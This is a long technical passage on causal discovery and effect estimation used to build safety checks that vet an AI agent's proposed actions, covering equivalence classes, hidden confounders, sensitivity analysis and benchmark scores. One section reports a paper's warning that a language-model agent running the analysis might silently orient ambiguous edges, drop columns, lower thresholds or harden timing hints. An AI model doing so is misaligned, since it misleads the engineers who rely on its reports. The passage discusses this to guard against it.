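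Adjusting for a rough measurement of U removes only part of the bias. Suppose a thermometer gives Q, which is U plus noise of variance 1. Adjusting for Q moves the estimate from +0.5 to 0, but the true effect is −1. A second thermometer, S, whose errors are independent of the first one's, allows a better method, which Chernozhukov and colleagues trace to work by Griliches in 1977. The method predicts S from T and Q, then regresses Y on T and that prediction. This gives a coefficient of −1 on T. If both thermometers hang in the same patch of sunlight, their errors are correlated and the method fails.

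These results also require strong links and a log free of selection bias. If the coefficient on the backlog were 0.1 instead of 0.6, the partial correlation of −0.42 would shrink to −0.06, and a test on 1,000 rows would miss it nearly half the time, making a confounded pair look unconfounded. *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) points out that a Y structure rules out confounding only if there is no selection bias. A log that keeps only the runs that ended without a shutdown would violate that condition. The paper proves that an extended version of the Y structure, also on four variables, rules out selection on the cause as well.

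### Reading too much into an edge

A PAG is easy to misread because its arrows look like those in an ordinary causal graph. In the graphs that Rovai's verifier uses, a hidden confounder has its own double-headed arrow, which can appear alongside T → Y. A PAG allows only one edge per pair of variables, so when T causes Y and a hidden confounder also links them, the correct edge is T → Y alone.

Suppose an engineer knows that clock speed affects temperature and so changes T o–o Y to T → Y. The new edge is correct, but a program may then copy it into an effect check that looks for confounding only in a separate mark. With no such mark, the check treats T and Y as unconfounded, runs the regression and certifies +0.41. Only a visible arrow would justify treating them as unconfounded.

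Circles get lost in a similar way. To score FCI against known graphs, the FoundCause study discussed below counts A o→ B as a plain arrow from A to B. This is reasonable for a benchmark, where each edge needs a definite answer, but in a safety check it would turn "B does not cause A" into "A causes B".

*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2026) warns that language models could make such misreadings more common. Analysts increasingly ask an agent to run the algorithm and explain the graph, and a fluent explanation can sound more definite than the method warrants. The agent might orient an ambiguous edge to make the graph easier to read, drop a column without mentioning it, or lower a threshold until a hidden variable appears. The paper proposes letting agents inspect data, suggest methods and explain results, but keeping them out of the discovery step and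 recording every suggestion separately from the algorithm's output.

The article is a position paper with one case study. It doesn't measure how often agents overread graphs, and it lists benchmarks for this as future work. But its advice is easy to follow in a safety check. The program can read the edge marks from the algorithm's output file rather than from a summary. A path check can count every edge that might be an arrow, and an effect check can treat every arrow that isn't visible as possibly confounded, though both rules cause more false alarms.

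### Predicting hidden confounders from synthetic examples

FCI puts a circle at the end of an edge when the independences in the data don't determine which mark belongs there. A neural network can give a probability instead. *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) trains a network of about 139 million parameters that takes a table of data and returns two matrices in one pass. One holds the probability of each arrow, and the other holds the probability that each pair of variables shares a hidden common cause.

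All the training data are synthetic. A generator draws a random causal model, simulates 100 to 599 rows and then hides some variables, preferably ones with several effects. The network receives the remaining variables, usually between 2 and 50 columns. Since the hidden variables are known, the generator can label each remaining pair as confounded or not. It produces about 15,200 tasks in each of 300 rounds of training, with many kinds of graph, equation and noise.

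Inside the network, eight learned vectors stand for possible hidden causes. For each variable i and each candidate k, the network computes a probability Sᵢₖ that k influences i. It then combines them:

Cᵢⱼ = 1 − ∏ₖ (1 − Sᵢₖ Sⱼₖ).

If one candidate influences the first variable with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.7, and the others contribute nothing, then C is 0.56. A correction based on the pair's statistics, such as their correlation, raises or lowers C. The network flags the pair if the result is above 0.5.

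The three models produce identical data for the two-column data-centre log, so the prediction can't be based on evidence about U. The network must give the same answer for all three, and that answer depends on how often the generator drew each kind of model. Blöbaum and colleagues accept that methods of this type have the same limits as others and that the training data act as a prior. When the data are non-Gaussian or the relations are curved, the shape of the distribution can contain real clues, but the network learned to interpret them from its generator's models, which a given data centre may not resemble.

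In a control experiment, Blöbaum and colleagues ran the network on 14 benchmark data sets, first with some variables removed and then with the complete tables, where every common cause was visible. The network flagged 19.2% of pairs with variables removed and 19.0% with the complete tables. FCI's flags hardly changed either. They conclude that a flag indicates at most that two variables share a common cause, whether or not the table contains it. An effect check can adjust only for measured causes, so it requires a distinction between measured and unmeasured causes that the flags don't provide.

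A pair that the network doesn't flag may still be confounded. Even on fresh data from its own generator, the network finds only about a quarter of the confounded pairs. The generator also removes the label "confounded" from any pair whose correlation is below 0.1. This makes sense for training, since weak links are hard to learn, but it also removes the label in the version of the example where cold air adds 2 per unit. There, the confounder completely masks an effect of −1, so the correlation is 0 and the network would learn that the pair has no hidden confounder.

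### How strong would the confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis accepts that there may be a hidden confounder and asks how strong it must be to overturn the verdict. Chernozhukov and colleagues adapt a formula by Cinelli and Hazlett for this purpose. In a linear model, the bias satisfies

bias² = A · B/(1 − B) · V.

Here B is the share of the variance in T that the confounder explains. A is the share that it explains of the variance in Y left over by T, once we have also removed from the confounder whatever T predicts. V is the leftover variance in Y divided by the variance of T. The data supply V, which is 5.5/2 = 2.75 in the example. They don't supply A or B, so we try different values:

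| Share of T explained (B) | Share of leftover Y explained (A) | Largest bias | Effect in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.06 | +0.44 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.17 | +0.33 |
| 26% | 26% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.50 | −1 |

The last row describes the real U. The third row gives the robustness value, the strength at which a confounder equally associated with action and outcome would cancel the whole estimate. A strength of 22% is enough to reduce the lower bound of +0.41 to 0, which would change the check's verdict. With more data, this figure rises towards 26% but no further. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025) describes a confounder whose associations with action and outcome are both below the robustness value as "logically incapable" of explaining the effect away. If only one association is below that value, the other has to be far enough above it to compensate.

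The formula therefore changes the question from whether there is a hidden confounder to whether one could explain 22% of both, which someone still has to judge. People usually do this by comparing the unknown variable with known ones. Chernozhukov and colleagues do so with survey data on the war in Darfur, to estimate how direct experience of violence affects attitudes towards peace. The measured background variables explain about 1% of who experienced violence and at most 15% of the remaining variation in attitudes. If a hidden confounder is no stronger than that, the estimated effect of about 0.1 can't fall below roughly 0.074.

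Some checks assume that an unmeasured variable is only as strong as a measured one, and their conclusions depend heavily on that assumption. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) repeats a warning from the literature that bias from observed variables need not be informative about bias from unobserved ones. Researchers can also define "as strong as" in several ways, which lead to different checks. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists the use of domain knowledge to make such comparisons as an open problem.

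Agents' logs call for particular caution because an operator or an earlier agent chose each action for a reason, and that reason may be a variable that the log leaves out. In a survey of violence, by contrast, nobody assigns the violence by a rule. If the operators had followed the air temperature so closely that it explained 95% of the clock speed, B/(1 − B) would be 19. With V still at 2.75, the temperature would then have to explain only 0.5% of the leftover variance in the margin to cancel the estimate. Comparing the temperature with weakly related background variables would not reveal this.

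Sensitivity analysis still improves the check because it makes the assumption about unmeasured confounders specific. If the rest of the graph is right and the check requires a bound that holds for any confounder up to a stated strength, the probability of passing a harmful action is at most α plus the probability that the real confounder is stronger. An engineer who knows how the operators chose their actions can help estimate that second probability.

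### When the causal variables themselves are missing

So far the log has had a column for the action and one for the protected variable. The log of an agent that works from camera images or text may have neither. The agent's raw inputs are pixels or words, and the variables that belong in a causal graph, such as the distance between a robot and a person, have to be learned from them. Researchers call this causal representation learning.

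The basic limit takes only a few lines to show. Let Z₁ be the robot's distance from the nearest person and Z₂ the brightness of the room, both standardised, Gaussian and independent, and let every image be some function of the two. Now define

- C₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2
- C₂ = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2

These are also independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and Z₁ and Z₂ can be computed from them. A model built on C₁ and C₂ therefore reproduces the distribution of images exactly, and even unlimited images can't reveal that it uses the wrong variables. If a safety check treats C₁ as the distance, it will pass an action that moves the robot one unit closer to the person and turns the lights up by one unit, because that action leaves C₁ unchanged.

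This ambiguity mostly disappears if the raw inputs are linear mixtures of independent variables and at most one of those variables is Gaussian. We can then recover the variables up to their order, sign and scale. But images aren't linear mixtures of distances and brightness. If the mixing can be any invertible function, many other ways of scrambling the variables fit the inputs equally well, even when the variables aren't Gaussian.

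The arrows are just as uncertain. Suppose a sensor turns on a lamp when someone comes near, so that brightness (Z₂) depends on distance (Z₁) as Z₂ = −Z₁ + N, where N is independent noise. The image is a function of Z₁ and Z₂, but we can also write it as a more complicated function of Z₁ and N, which have no arrow between them. Without some restriction on how variables turn into images, we can't tell from observational data which description is right.

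Progress therefore requires further information, which can come from experiments that each change one underlying variable or from several separate indicators for each hidden variable. The case study in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* takes the second approach, using nearly 20,000 people's answers to 50 personality test questions. The algorithm groups many of the answers under hidden variables that resemble traits such as extraversion. Zheng and colleagues caution that such a variable may match a known trait, mix several groups of questions, reflect a style of answering or come from the method's assumptions.

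Even when a method successfully recovers the variables, it usually leaves their order and scale undetermined. Applying a rule such as "stay at least one metre away" requires knowing which learned variable is the distance and how many of its units make a metre. Somebody has to measure the real distance for a sample of images, for example with a laser rangefinder, and calibrate the learned variable against it. This makes the distance variable reliable within the range of the sample, but anything in the room that the model failed to separate out can still confound the action's effect on distance.

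## Graphs that fit the same data equally well

Several causal graphs may fit the data even if the log records every common cause and every independence test is correct, and these graphs can lead to different conclusions about whether an action is safe.

Suppose that an online shop runs separate services for search, pricing and checkout. X, Y and Z are the lengths of their queues, and Z is the protected variable. Congestion can spread forwards, because a busy service passes on more requests, or backwards, because a slow service keeps its callers waiting. Measure each queue in standard deviations from its average. In the log (the numbers are again invented), X and Y have a correlation of 0.6, and so do Y and Z. X and Z have a correlation of 0.36, which disappears once we hold Y fixed. The PC algorithm returns X – Y – Z without arrowheads, which leaves three graphs:

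| Graph | Where congestion starts | Effect of X on Z |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Search | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| X ← Y → Z | Pricing | 0 |
| X ← Y ← Z | Checkout | 0 |

An agent proposes an action that raises X by one unit, and the safety limit allows Z to rise by at most 0.2. The action breaks the limit in the first graph but stays within it in the other two.

Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are Markov equivalent. *Causal Inference and Causal Explanation with Background Knowledge* (2013) restates Verma and Pearl's theorem that two DAGs are Markov equivalent if and only if they have edges between the same pairs of variables and the same unshielded colliders. An unshielded collider is a variable with two parents that share no edge, like Y in X → Y ← Z. That graph is not in the table because it would make X and Z independent. If the equations are linear and the noise is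 Gaussian, equivalent graphs also fit every data set equally well.

A completed partially directed acyclic graph, or CPDAG, represents an equivalence class. Partial ancestral graphs serve the same purpose when there may be hidden variables. An arrow in a CPDAG appears in every graph of the class, while an undirected edge points one way in some graphs and the other way in others. We can't choose these directions independently. In the shop example, the two undirected edges can be directed in four ways, but only three of the resulting graphs are in the class.

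### One graph, the average or the worst case

A program that needs a single graph can orient the undirected edges in any way that creates no cycle and no new unshielded collider. The safety check approves the agent's action under two of the three possible graphs. Relying on one graph assumes that it is the true one, although the other two fit the data just as well.

Averaging over the class gives an effect of (0.36 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.12, so the action passes again. Using this average means assuming that the three graphs are equally likely and that the average is the right number to compare with the limit. The second assumption is hard to defend for a safety limit, because even if the harmful graph had a probability of 55%, the average would be 0.198 and the action would still pass.

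The average also depends on which other variables the log contains. Suppose it includes two more services, V and W, and PC returns V – W – X – Y – Z. This class has five graphs, one for each service where congestion could start. X influences Z in three of them, so the average rises to 0.216 and the check now blocks the action, even though nothing about X, Y or Z has changed.

The worst-case rule uses the largest effect in the class, 0.36, and blocks the action. It assumes only that the true graph is in the class. If an effect check requires the confidence bound from every graph to be on the safe side, the second term of the bound α + P(graph wrong) becomes the probability that the true graph is missing from the class. That probability can still be large. In the server example, the wrong graph A → M ← H is the only graph in its class, so even the worst-case rule finds that capacity has zero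 effect on delay.

The worst-case rule causes false alarms. Suppose that ten services stand in a row with checkout at the end, that neighbours have a correlation of 0.6, and that all the edges are undirected. A path check must block actions on all nine other services. If the ten possible graphs are equally likely, only 4.5 of the nine influence checkout on average, so half of the blocks are unnecessary. An effect check blocks only the three nearest services, because the largest possible effect falls to 0.6⁴ = 0.13 at a distance of four steps. The agent can also request a smaller change. In the three-service shop, raising X by 0.55 units instead of 1 would be safe in every graph.

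### Computing the possible effects

The worst-case rule needs the set of effects that the class allows, and listing every graph soon becomes impractical. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, avoid the list because, in a linear Gaussian model, a regression that adjusts for the parents of X is enough to find its effect in any one graph. (If the outcome is itself a parent of X, the effect is zero.) *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) describes the method under the name IDA. It works as follows:

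1. Learn the CPDAG and find the variables that share an undirected edge with X.
2. Take each subset of these neighbours in turn and suppose that its members are parents of X and the other neighbours are not.
3. Discard the subset if this creates a new unshielded collider at X.
4. For each remaining subset, run the regression with those parents included and record the coefficient.

In an example from Maathuis and colleagues, undirected edges connect the action variable X₁ to X₂ and X₄, and X₂ to X₃. These edges can be directed in eight ways, four of which give valid graphs. There are four possible sets of parents for X₁: none, X₂, X₄, or both. The method rules out the last because X₂ and X₄ share no edge, so X₁ would become a new unshielded collider. Three regressions, one for each remaining parent set, therefore cover all four graphs.

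The third step looks only at the edges around X, but Maathuis and colleagues prove that every subset that passes it is the parent set of X in at least one graph of the class. The method therefore finds exactly the same distinct effects as the full list would, and it can take far less computation. With 50 separate pairs of variables, each joined by an undirected edge, the class has 2⁵⁰ graphs, or about 10¹⁵, but any one action needs at most two regressions.

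The method's output omits how many graphs produce each effect. In the shop example, it returns 0.36 and 0, which average to 0.18, while the average over all the graphs is 0.12. The output alone is therefore not enough for averaging over graphs, but the worst-case rule doesn't need the counts.

A safety check also has to summarise the set differently from the original application, by using the most harmful effect in it. Maathuis and colleagues wanted to find genes that affect riboflavin production in a bacterium, so they ranked genes by the smallest absolute effect in each set. That number is a lower bound on the size of the true effect, so it makes sense for choosing promising experiments. In the shop, the smallest effect is zero, and a check that used it would approve the action.

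With finite data, errors in the learned graph carry over into the method's estimates. The proof that these estimates converge assumes that nonzero partial correlations stay above a limit that shrinks slowly as the data grow, an assumption much like λ-strong-faithfulness. The local test is also not enough for actions that set several variables at once, as *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (2014) points out. If X and Y share an undirected edge, either could be a parent of the other, but not both in the same graph.

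### How large the classes get

If every pair among p variables shares an edge, there are no unshielded colliders, and each ordering of the variables gives a different graph in the same equivalence class. The class then contains p! graphs, or 3,628,800 for ten variables.

Most classes are far smaller. *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (2013) counted all DAGs with up to ten variables by computer and found that the ratio of classes to graphs settles at about 0.267, or an average of 3.7 graphs per class. Classes with a single member are the most common. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) reports that later work proved that the expected class size of a uniformly random DAG stays below a constant however many variables there are.

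These averages give every DAG the same weight, and almost all DAGs on many variables are dense. Dense random graphs contain many unshielded colliders, which fix the direction of most edges. Real causal graphs are probably sparser. For random graphs whose average number of neighbours stays fixed, Jahn and colleagues prove that class size grows almost exponentially with the number of variables. The main reason is that we can reverse an edge A → B without changing any independence if A has no parents and is the only parent of B. Twenty such edges that share no variables already give 2²⁰ graphs, about a million.

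The theorem describes growth in very large graphs and is little help for a system of ordinary size. Even for a graph with a million variables and an edge probability of 6 in a million, the paper's formula guarantees less than one reversible edge. The true number is presumably much higher. Jahn and colleagues call for simulations on small graphs.

They also prove that classes are exponentially large on average for uniformly random graphs with hidden confounders or feedback loops. Part of this ambiguity doesn't matter to a path check. If A → B → C and a hidden confounder links B and C, adding a direct arrow A → C changes no independence, but A has a route to C either way. Reversing a feedback loop, with suitable changes to the arrows that enter it, also leaves every variable with routes to the same variables as before. The extra arrow does matter to an effect check, because it would invalidate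 A as an instrumental variable for the effect of B on C, and whether it exists can't be determined from the independences.

### Questions with one answer

A check can be sound without a unique graph, because all the graphs that fit the data may give the same result for the action under review. *A Local Method for Identifying Causal Relations under Markov Equivalence* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calls X a definite cause of Z if every graph in the equivalence class has a directed path from X to Z, a definite non-cause if none does, and a possible cause otherwise. A path check can approve an action on a definite non-cause, whichever graph is true.

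An undirected edge at X doesn't always leave the question open. In a medical example that Fang and colleagues use, the CPDAG contains two routes from smoking to dyspnoea (shortness of breath):

- smoking – lung cancer → "lung cancer or tuberculosis" → dyspnoea
- smoking – bronchitis → dyspnoea

The edges linking smoking to lung cancer and bronchitis are both undirected. Lung cancer and bronchitis share no edge, so they can't both be parents of smoking, since that would create a new unshielded collider. At least one of the two edges must therefore point away from smoking, and a directed path continues from there to dyspnoea. This makes smoking a definite cause of dyspnoea, although no single path between them is directed in every graph.

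Perković (2019), in *Identifying causal effects in maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graphs*, proves that the class determines the size of X's effect on Z if and only if no possibly causal path from X to Z starts with an undirected edge. A path is possibly causal if no arrow between its variables points back towards X. At least one such path from smoking to dyspnoea starts with an undirected edge, so the size of the effect can differ between graphs even though smoking is a cause of dyspnoea in all of them.

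Undirected edges elsewhere in the graph are harmless. In Rovai's database example, one of the two volumes that the program adjusts for might also influence the other, but the direction is unknown. The estimate is the same for both directions as long as the arrows into and out of the index are known.

An effect check doesn't require an exact effect size, only whether the effect exceeds the limit. With a limit of 0.2, the check approves the action if the possible effects are 0 and 0.15 and blocks it if they are 0.3 and 0.5, whichever graph it uses. It requires more information about the graph only when the possible effects fall on both sides of the limit, as in the shop example.

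### Knowledge that orients edges

Knowing the direction of one edge can be enough to decide whether the action passes. If the shop's engineers know that pricing influences search (Y → X), X has no effect on Z in either of the two remaining graphs, so the action can pass even though the edge between Y and Z stays undirected. If they know that search influences pricing (X → Y), the other edge must be Y → Z, because Z → Y would make Y a collider. X then affects Z, and the action fails.

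*Interpreting and using CPDAGs with background knowledge* (Perković, Kalisch and Maathuis, 2017) shows how easy it is to misread the graph after adding such a fact. In its example, edges join every pair of the four variables A, B, C and D except A and C, and the class has ten graphs. Learning that D → B leaves five. The path B – C – D still looks like a possible route from B to D, but B → C → D would form a cycle with D → B. A path check that only follows undirected edges would therefore block an action on B for no reason. The procedure that adds the facts also reports a failure if they contradict the learned class, in which case the facts or the class must be wrong.

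Time order is the most natural source of such facts, since a later event can't cause an earlier one. But as in the autoscaler example, hourly rows don't show the order of events that happen seconds apart. Timestamps can also mislead when a monitor polls one service every minute and another every ten minutes, because they record when the monitor polled the service rather than when the event happened. Zheng and colleagues warn that a language-model agent running the analysis might turn hints about timing into fixed constraints without the user noticing.

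It also helps to know how the action variable, X, was set. If an earlier agent set X at random, no other variable in the log influenced it, so every edge at X must point away from it. If the agent followed a rule, edges into X can come only from information the agent used. This reasoning fails if an operator sometimes overrode the agent in response to Y, or if the log records the resulting queue rather than the setting the agent chose.

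Aggregation also weakens methods that use non-Gaussian noise to orient edges, because averages of many readings are close to Gaussian. For example, exponential noise has a skewness of 2, but the average of 3,600 independent readings, one for each second of an hour, has a skewness of 2/60, or about 0.03. With 1,000 rows of hourly averages, the sampling error of the estimated skewness is about 0.08, so the asymmetry is too small to detect reliably.

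Differences between periods provide another clue to causal direction, provided that only one mechanism changes. Suppose X causes Y and the variance of X doubles in busy weeks. The slope from a regression of Y on X stays at 0.6, but the slope from a regression of X on Y rises from 0.6 to 0.88. The stable slope points to X as the cause. If a software release changes how both services handle requests, both slopes may change, and comparing them then doesn't identify the causal direction.

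Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Representation of Causal Background Knowledge*, found in simulations that background knowledge can significantly improve the chance of determining an effect. They also proved that any set of facts about arrows and paths is equivalent to a partially directed graph plus some leftover conditions of the form "at least one of these arrows exists", and that whether the class determines an effect depends only on the partially directed graph. The leftover conditions can still rule out some candidate graphs, so an action may be safe in all that remain.

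### How many experiments orient every edge

Engineers who lack such knowledge can run experiments instead. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) shows how many they need, assuming no hidden confounders, no selection bias and no feedback. If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to find any graph on N > 2 variables, and some graphs require that many. If an experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, the number falls to log₂(N) + 1, rounded down. For 50 variables, that is 6 experiments instead of 49.

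Fewer experiments are needed when the equivalence class is already known. An experiment orients an edge if it randomises exactly one of the two variables the edge joins, because their association then survives only if the arrow points away from the randomised variable. *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2012) treats the choice of experiments as a graph-colouring problem. The method gives different colours to any two variables joined by an undirected edge, then numbers the colours in binary. Each experiment randomises the variables whose colour number has a 1 in a given position. Neighbours have different colours, so their numbers differ in at least one position, and the experiment for that position orients their edge.

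The number of experiments needed is log₂(ω), rounded up, where ω is the size of the largest group of variables in which every pair shares an undirected edge. In a row of services, ω is 2, so one experiment is enough, however long the row. But that experiment may have to randomise half the services at once.

Checking a proposed graph can take fewer experiments than finding one. Choo, Shiragur and Bhattacharyya (2022) consider experiments on one variable at a time in *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs*. If an expert says where congestion starts in a row of 1,000 services, randomising that service is enough to confirm or refute the answer. Without the expert, one can randomise the middle service, see which side the source is on, and repeat with that half, which takes about ten experiments. Choo and colleagues prove that a search of this general kind needs at most on the order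 of log n times as many experiments as verification, where n is the number of variables.

All these results assume that each experiment gives a perfect answer. Hauser and Bühlmann also simulated finite samples. For graphs with 30 variables and 50 observations per experiment, carefully chosen interventions did no better than random ones, because estimation errors mattered more than the choice of target. With 5,000 observations per experiment, the carefully chosen interventions did clearly better.

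Checking a single action doesn't require orienting every edge. Randomising X orients all the edges at X, which fixes its parents and therefore its effect, however large the class is. If randomising X is too risky, randomising one of its neighbours may be enough. In the shop, engineers could vary the pricing queue and watch the search queue. If the search queue responds, Y is a parent of X and the agent's action can't affect checkout. Otherwise, the effect is 0.36 and the action is over the limit.

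## How well causal discovery does on benchmarks

A causal discovery benchmark gives a method only the data from a system whose causal graph is already known, then compares the learned graph with the true one. The result is usually a single number. Whether that number is relevant to safety depends on which mistakes it counts.

### What the scores count

Most studies use one or more of four scores:

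- Structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of edges one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the learned graph into the true one. Lower is better.
- Structural intervention distance (SID) is the number of wrong effects. For every ordered pair of variables, one adjusts for the first variable's parents in the learned graph and checks whether this gives its true effect on the second. Lower is better.
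- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of drawn arrows that are real) and recall (the share of real arrows that the method drew). A method that finds half of the real arrows, and half of whose own arrows are false, has an F1 of 0.5.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is for methods that rate each possible arrow instead of answering yes or no. It is the probability that a random real arrow gets a higher rating than a random absent one, so guessing gives 0.5.

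The petrol market shows how SHD can mislead. Income influences price and quantity, and price influences quantity. Suppose the data also contain five irrelevant columns, such as house number. One learned graph omits the arrow from income to price and is otherwise correct, so its SHD is 1. Another has all three real arrows plus a false arrow from each irrelevant column to price, so its SHD is 5.

An agent again proposes to raise the price, and the quantity sold must not fall. With the graph that lacks one arrow, an effect check estimates +1 instead of −1 and wrongly approves the action, as before. The graph with five false arrows only makes the check adjust for columns that don't matter, so it still estimates −1 and blocks the action.

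SID correctly ranks the graph with the missing arrow (SID 2) as worse than the graph with five false arrows (SID 0). But 2 wrong effects among 56 ordered pairs still looks like an excellent result, even though one of the two is the effect that the safety check depends on. An SID of 0 also doesn't make a graph safe for every use. A path check on the graph with five false arrows would block harmless changes to all five irrelevant columns.

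A method can also have a high AUROC and still produce a poor graph, because most possible arrows are absent. Fifty variables have 2,450 possible arrows between them. If 75 are real and the method ranks all of them below the same tenth of the absent ones, its AUROC is 0.9, but about 240 false arrows rank above the first real one.

### Why simulated data flatter some methods

Researchers rarely know the true graph of a real system, so they mostly test causal discovery methods on simulated data. A typical simulator draws a random graph, gives each arrow a random coefficient, and adds noise of variance 1 to every variable. In a chain of five variables where each equals the previous one plus such noise, the variances are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order without any causal reasoning.

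Methods that minimise squared prediction error, such as NOTEARS, use this clue automatically. Suppose X₁ has variance 1 and X₂ = X₁ + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. With the true graph, X₁ → X₂, the unexplained variance is 1 for X₁ and 1 for X₂, a total of 2. With X₂ → X₁, it is 2 for X₂ and 0.5 for X₁, a total of 2.5, so the method picks the true direction. If we rescale both variables to variance 1, both directions total 1.5 and the method can't distinguish them. If we keep the original data but record X₁ in millimetres instead of centimetres, the totals are 101 for the true direction and 52 for the false one, so the change of units reverses the arrow.

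Alexander Reisach and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2021. Yi, He and colleagues measured how large it is for newer methods in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025). The table shows their averages for linear systems with ten variables and 2,000 rows, before and after rescaling every column to variance 1. The maximum possible SID for ten variables is 90.

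| Method | SHD, original units | SID, original units | SHD, rescaled | SID, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS | 1.5 | 1.8 | 18.0 | 60.5 |
| DAGMA, a later method of the same kind | 1.2 | 3.3 | 17.9 | 58.7 |
| PC | 12.4 | 40.9 | 12.4 | 40.9 |
| GES | 13.8 | 32.0 | 13.8 | 32.0 |
| Sort by variance, then regress | 11.2 | 8.4 | 30.7 | 54.5 |
| Sort by predictability, then regress | 20.2 | 32.4 | 20.2 | 32.4 |
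| Random graph | 25.6 | 57.9 | 26.7 | 64.0 |

NOTEARS is nearly perfect before the data are rescaled, but afterward its estimated effects are wrong about as often as those from a random graph. Rescaling doesn't change the results of PC and GES, because neither depends on units.

Benchmarks now commonly rescale the data or test both versions, and some include sorting as a baseline that any serious method should beat. But rescaling doesn't remove every clue. The second sorting method orders variables by how well all the others predict them, which doesn't depend on units. Its SID of 32.4 is about the same as GES's and better than PC's. Newer simulators try to generate data without these patterns. Yi and colleagues also cite work showing that a different loss function makes linear NOTEARS-type methods insensitive to units.

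### Breaking one assumption at a time

Yi and colleagues ran twelve methods on more than 2,400 simulated data sets, each of which either met the methods' usual assumptions or broke one of eight. They conclude that methods of the NOTEARS type hold up well in every common scenario except a change of scale. The SIDs for linear methods on ten variables suggest a less flattering explanation:

| What goes wrong | NOTEARS | PC | Sort by variance |
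|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 40.9 | 8.4 |
| Hidden confounders | 9.5 | 58.1 | 12.6 |
| Measurement error | 19.6 | 48.0 | 11.4 |
| Cancelling effects | 3.1 | 40.6 | 13.5 |
| Nonlinear equations | 58.3 | 64.9 | 39.0 |

Sorting variables by variance has no way to handle confounders or measurement error, yet it beats PC in every row and NOTEARS in two. All of these data were in their original units, so much of the apparent robustness may come from variances that indicate the causal order. Variances don't indicate that order in an agent's log that mixes milliseconds, percentages and request counts, so the scale test is the most relevant of the eight.

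Two choices in the evaluation also raise the methods' scores, and an engineer who has only a learned graph can make neither. Yi and colleagues use whichever settings work best on each data set, which requires the true graph, and they count every undirected edge as if it pointed the right way.

In the nonlinear version of the cancellation test, cancelling direct effects improved the average SHD of most methods, from 17.1 to 15.4 for PC and from 13.5 to 8.6 for DAGMA. Yi and colleagues suggest that cancellation makes sparse graphs easier to infer. But SHD scores the whole graph, so we can't tell from these averages whether the methods found the arrows whose effects had cancelled, and a path check would need that information.

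For data recorded over time, Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026), in *TCD-Arena*, vary how badly each assumption fails. They test ten methods against 33 violations at five levels of severity, with 8,000 simulated series per violation and about 30 million runs in total. Three of the violations concern faithfulness. Two use the same structure as the server model, once with effects inside a single time step and once with effects spread over several. In the notation of that example,

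- M = 2vA + noise
- H = (d − v)A + 0.5M + noise

where v lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The route through M contributes 0.5 × 2v = v, which cancels the −v in the direct effect and leaves a total effect of exactly d. The benchmark lowers d in steps from 0.2 to 0. The remaining violation involves no cancellation and simply weakens the arrows, from coefficients between 0.12 and 0.24 down to between 0.03 and 0.05. The series have 250 or 1,000 time steps. At the hardest level, a typical single arrow is too weak for a 5% test on 1,000 independent rows to detect reliably.

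Stein and colleagues divide SHD by the number of real arrows, so an empty graph scores 1. On average over all violations and levels, VARLiNGAM is the best single method for delayed effects. It combines a regression on past values with a search for non-Gaussian noise, and scores 0.41, or about 41 mistakes per 100 real arrows. A plain regression on past values, known as a Granger model, scores 0.42. PCMCI, a relative of PC for time series, scores 0.60, slightly worse than simple correlations between each variable and the earlier values of the others, which score 0.58. A weighted combination of all the methods does best, at 0.36.

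These figures are optimistic too, because the benchmark uses the true graph to set the threshold for accepting an arrow. They also assume that the user knows the longest delay between cause and effect. VARLiNGAM's score worsens from 0.41 to 0.78 when it searches only shorter delays, but only to 0.43 when the search extends past the longest delay, so it is better to overestimate the delay when unsure.

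PCMCI+, an extension of PCMCI, scores 0.998 on effects within a single time step, about the same as an empty graph. It leaves many of those edges undirected, which this benchmark's scoring treats as mistakes, whereas Yi and colleagues count undirected edges as correct. Neither convention is right for a safety check, because a check can still use an undirected edge by treating it as a possible route.

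The benchmark can't rank the violations by danger, because Stein and colleagues set the severity of each one separately, raising it where possible until simple correlation does no better than chance. They also leave out feedback loops because they saw no meaningful way to increase the severity in steps, so the 33 violations don't include controllers that hide the effects they regulate.

### From simulators to real systems

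A few real systems have graphs that follow from physics or design. Causal chambers are laboratory devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, in which researchers can change the settings and record sensor readings. CausalRivers uses measurements from river networks, where water upstream affects water downstream but not the reverse. CausalBench uses experiments that disturb genes in single cells. Stein and colleagues, who also built CausalRivers, report that the Granger model was the most robust method on the river data for finding which stations influence which. It was also the most robust on their simulated series when the exact delay didn't matter. This agreement is some evidence that simulations with broken assumptions resemble real data more than ideal simulations do.

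Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, compare 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems and 13 real data tables. Of the simulated systems, 1,000 are random. Another 100 describe operations such as IT security, hospital care or water supply, and 100 are built around scientific formulas. In one of the operational systems, wildfire smoke enters homes through leaky walls, residents respond to alerts and portable filters, and the dose they inhale affects their symptoms. These systems have 17 to 25 variables and are the closest in the collection to what an agent might manage. The table gives average F1 scores on 1,000 rows without experiments:

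| Method | Random systems | Operations | Scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
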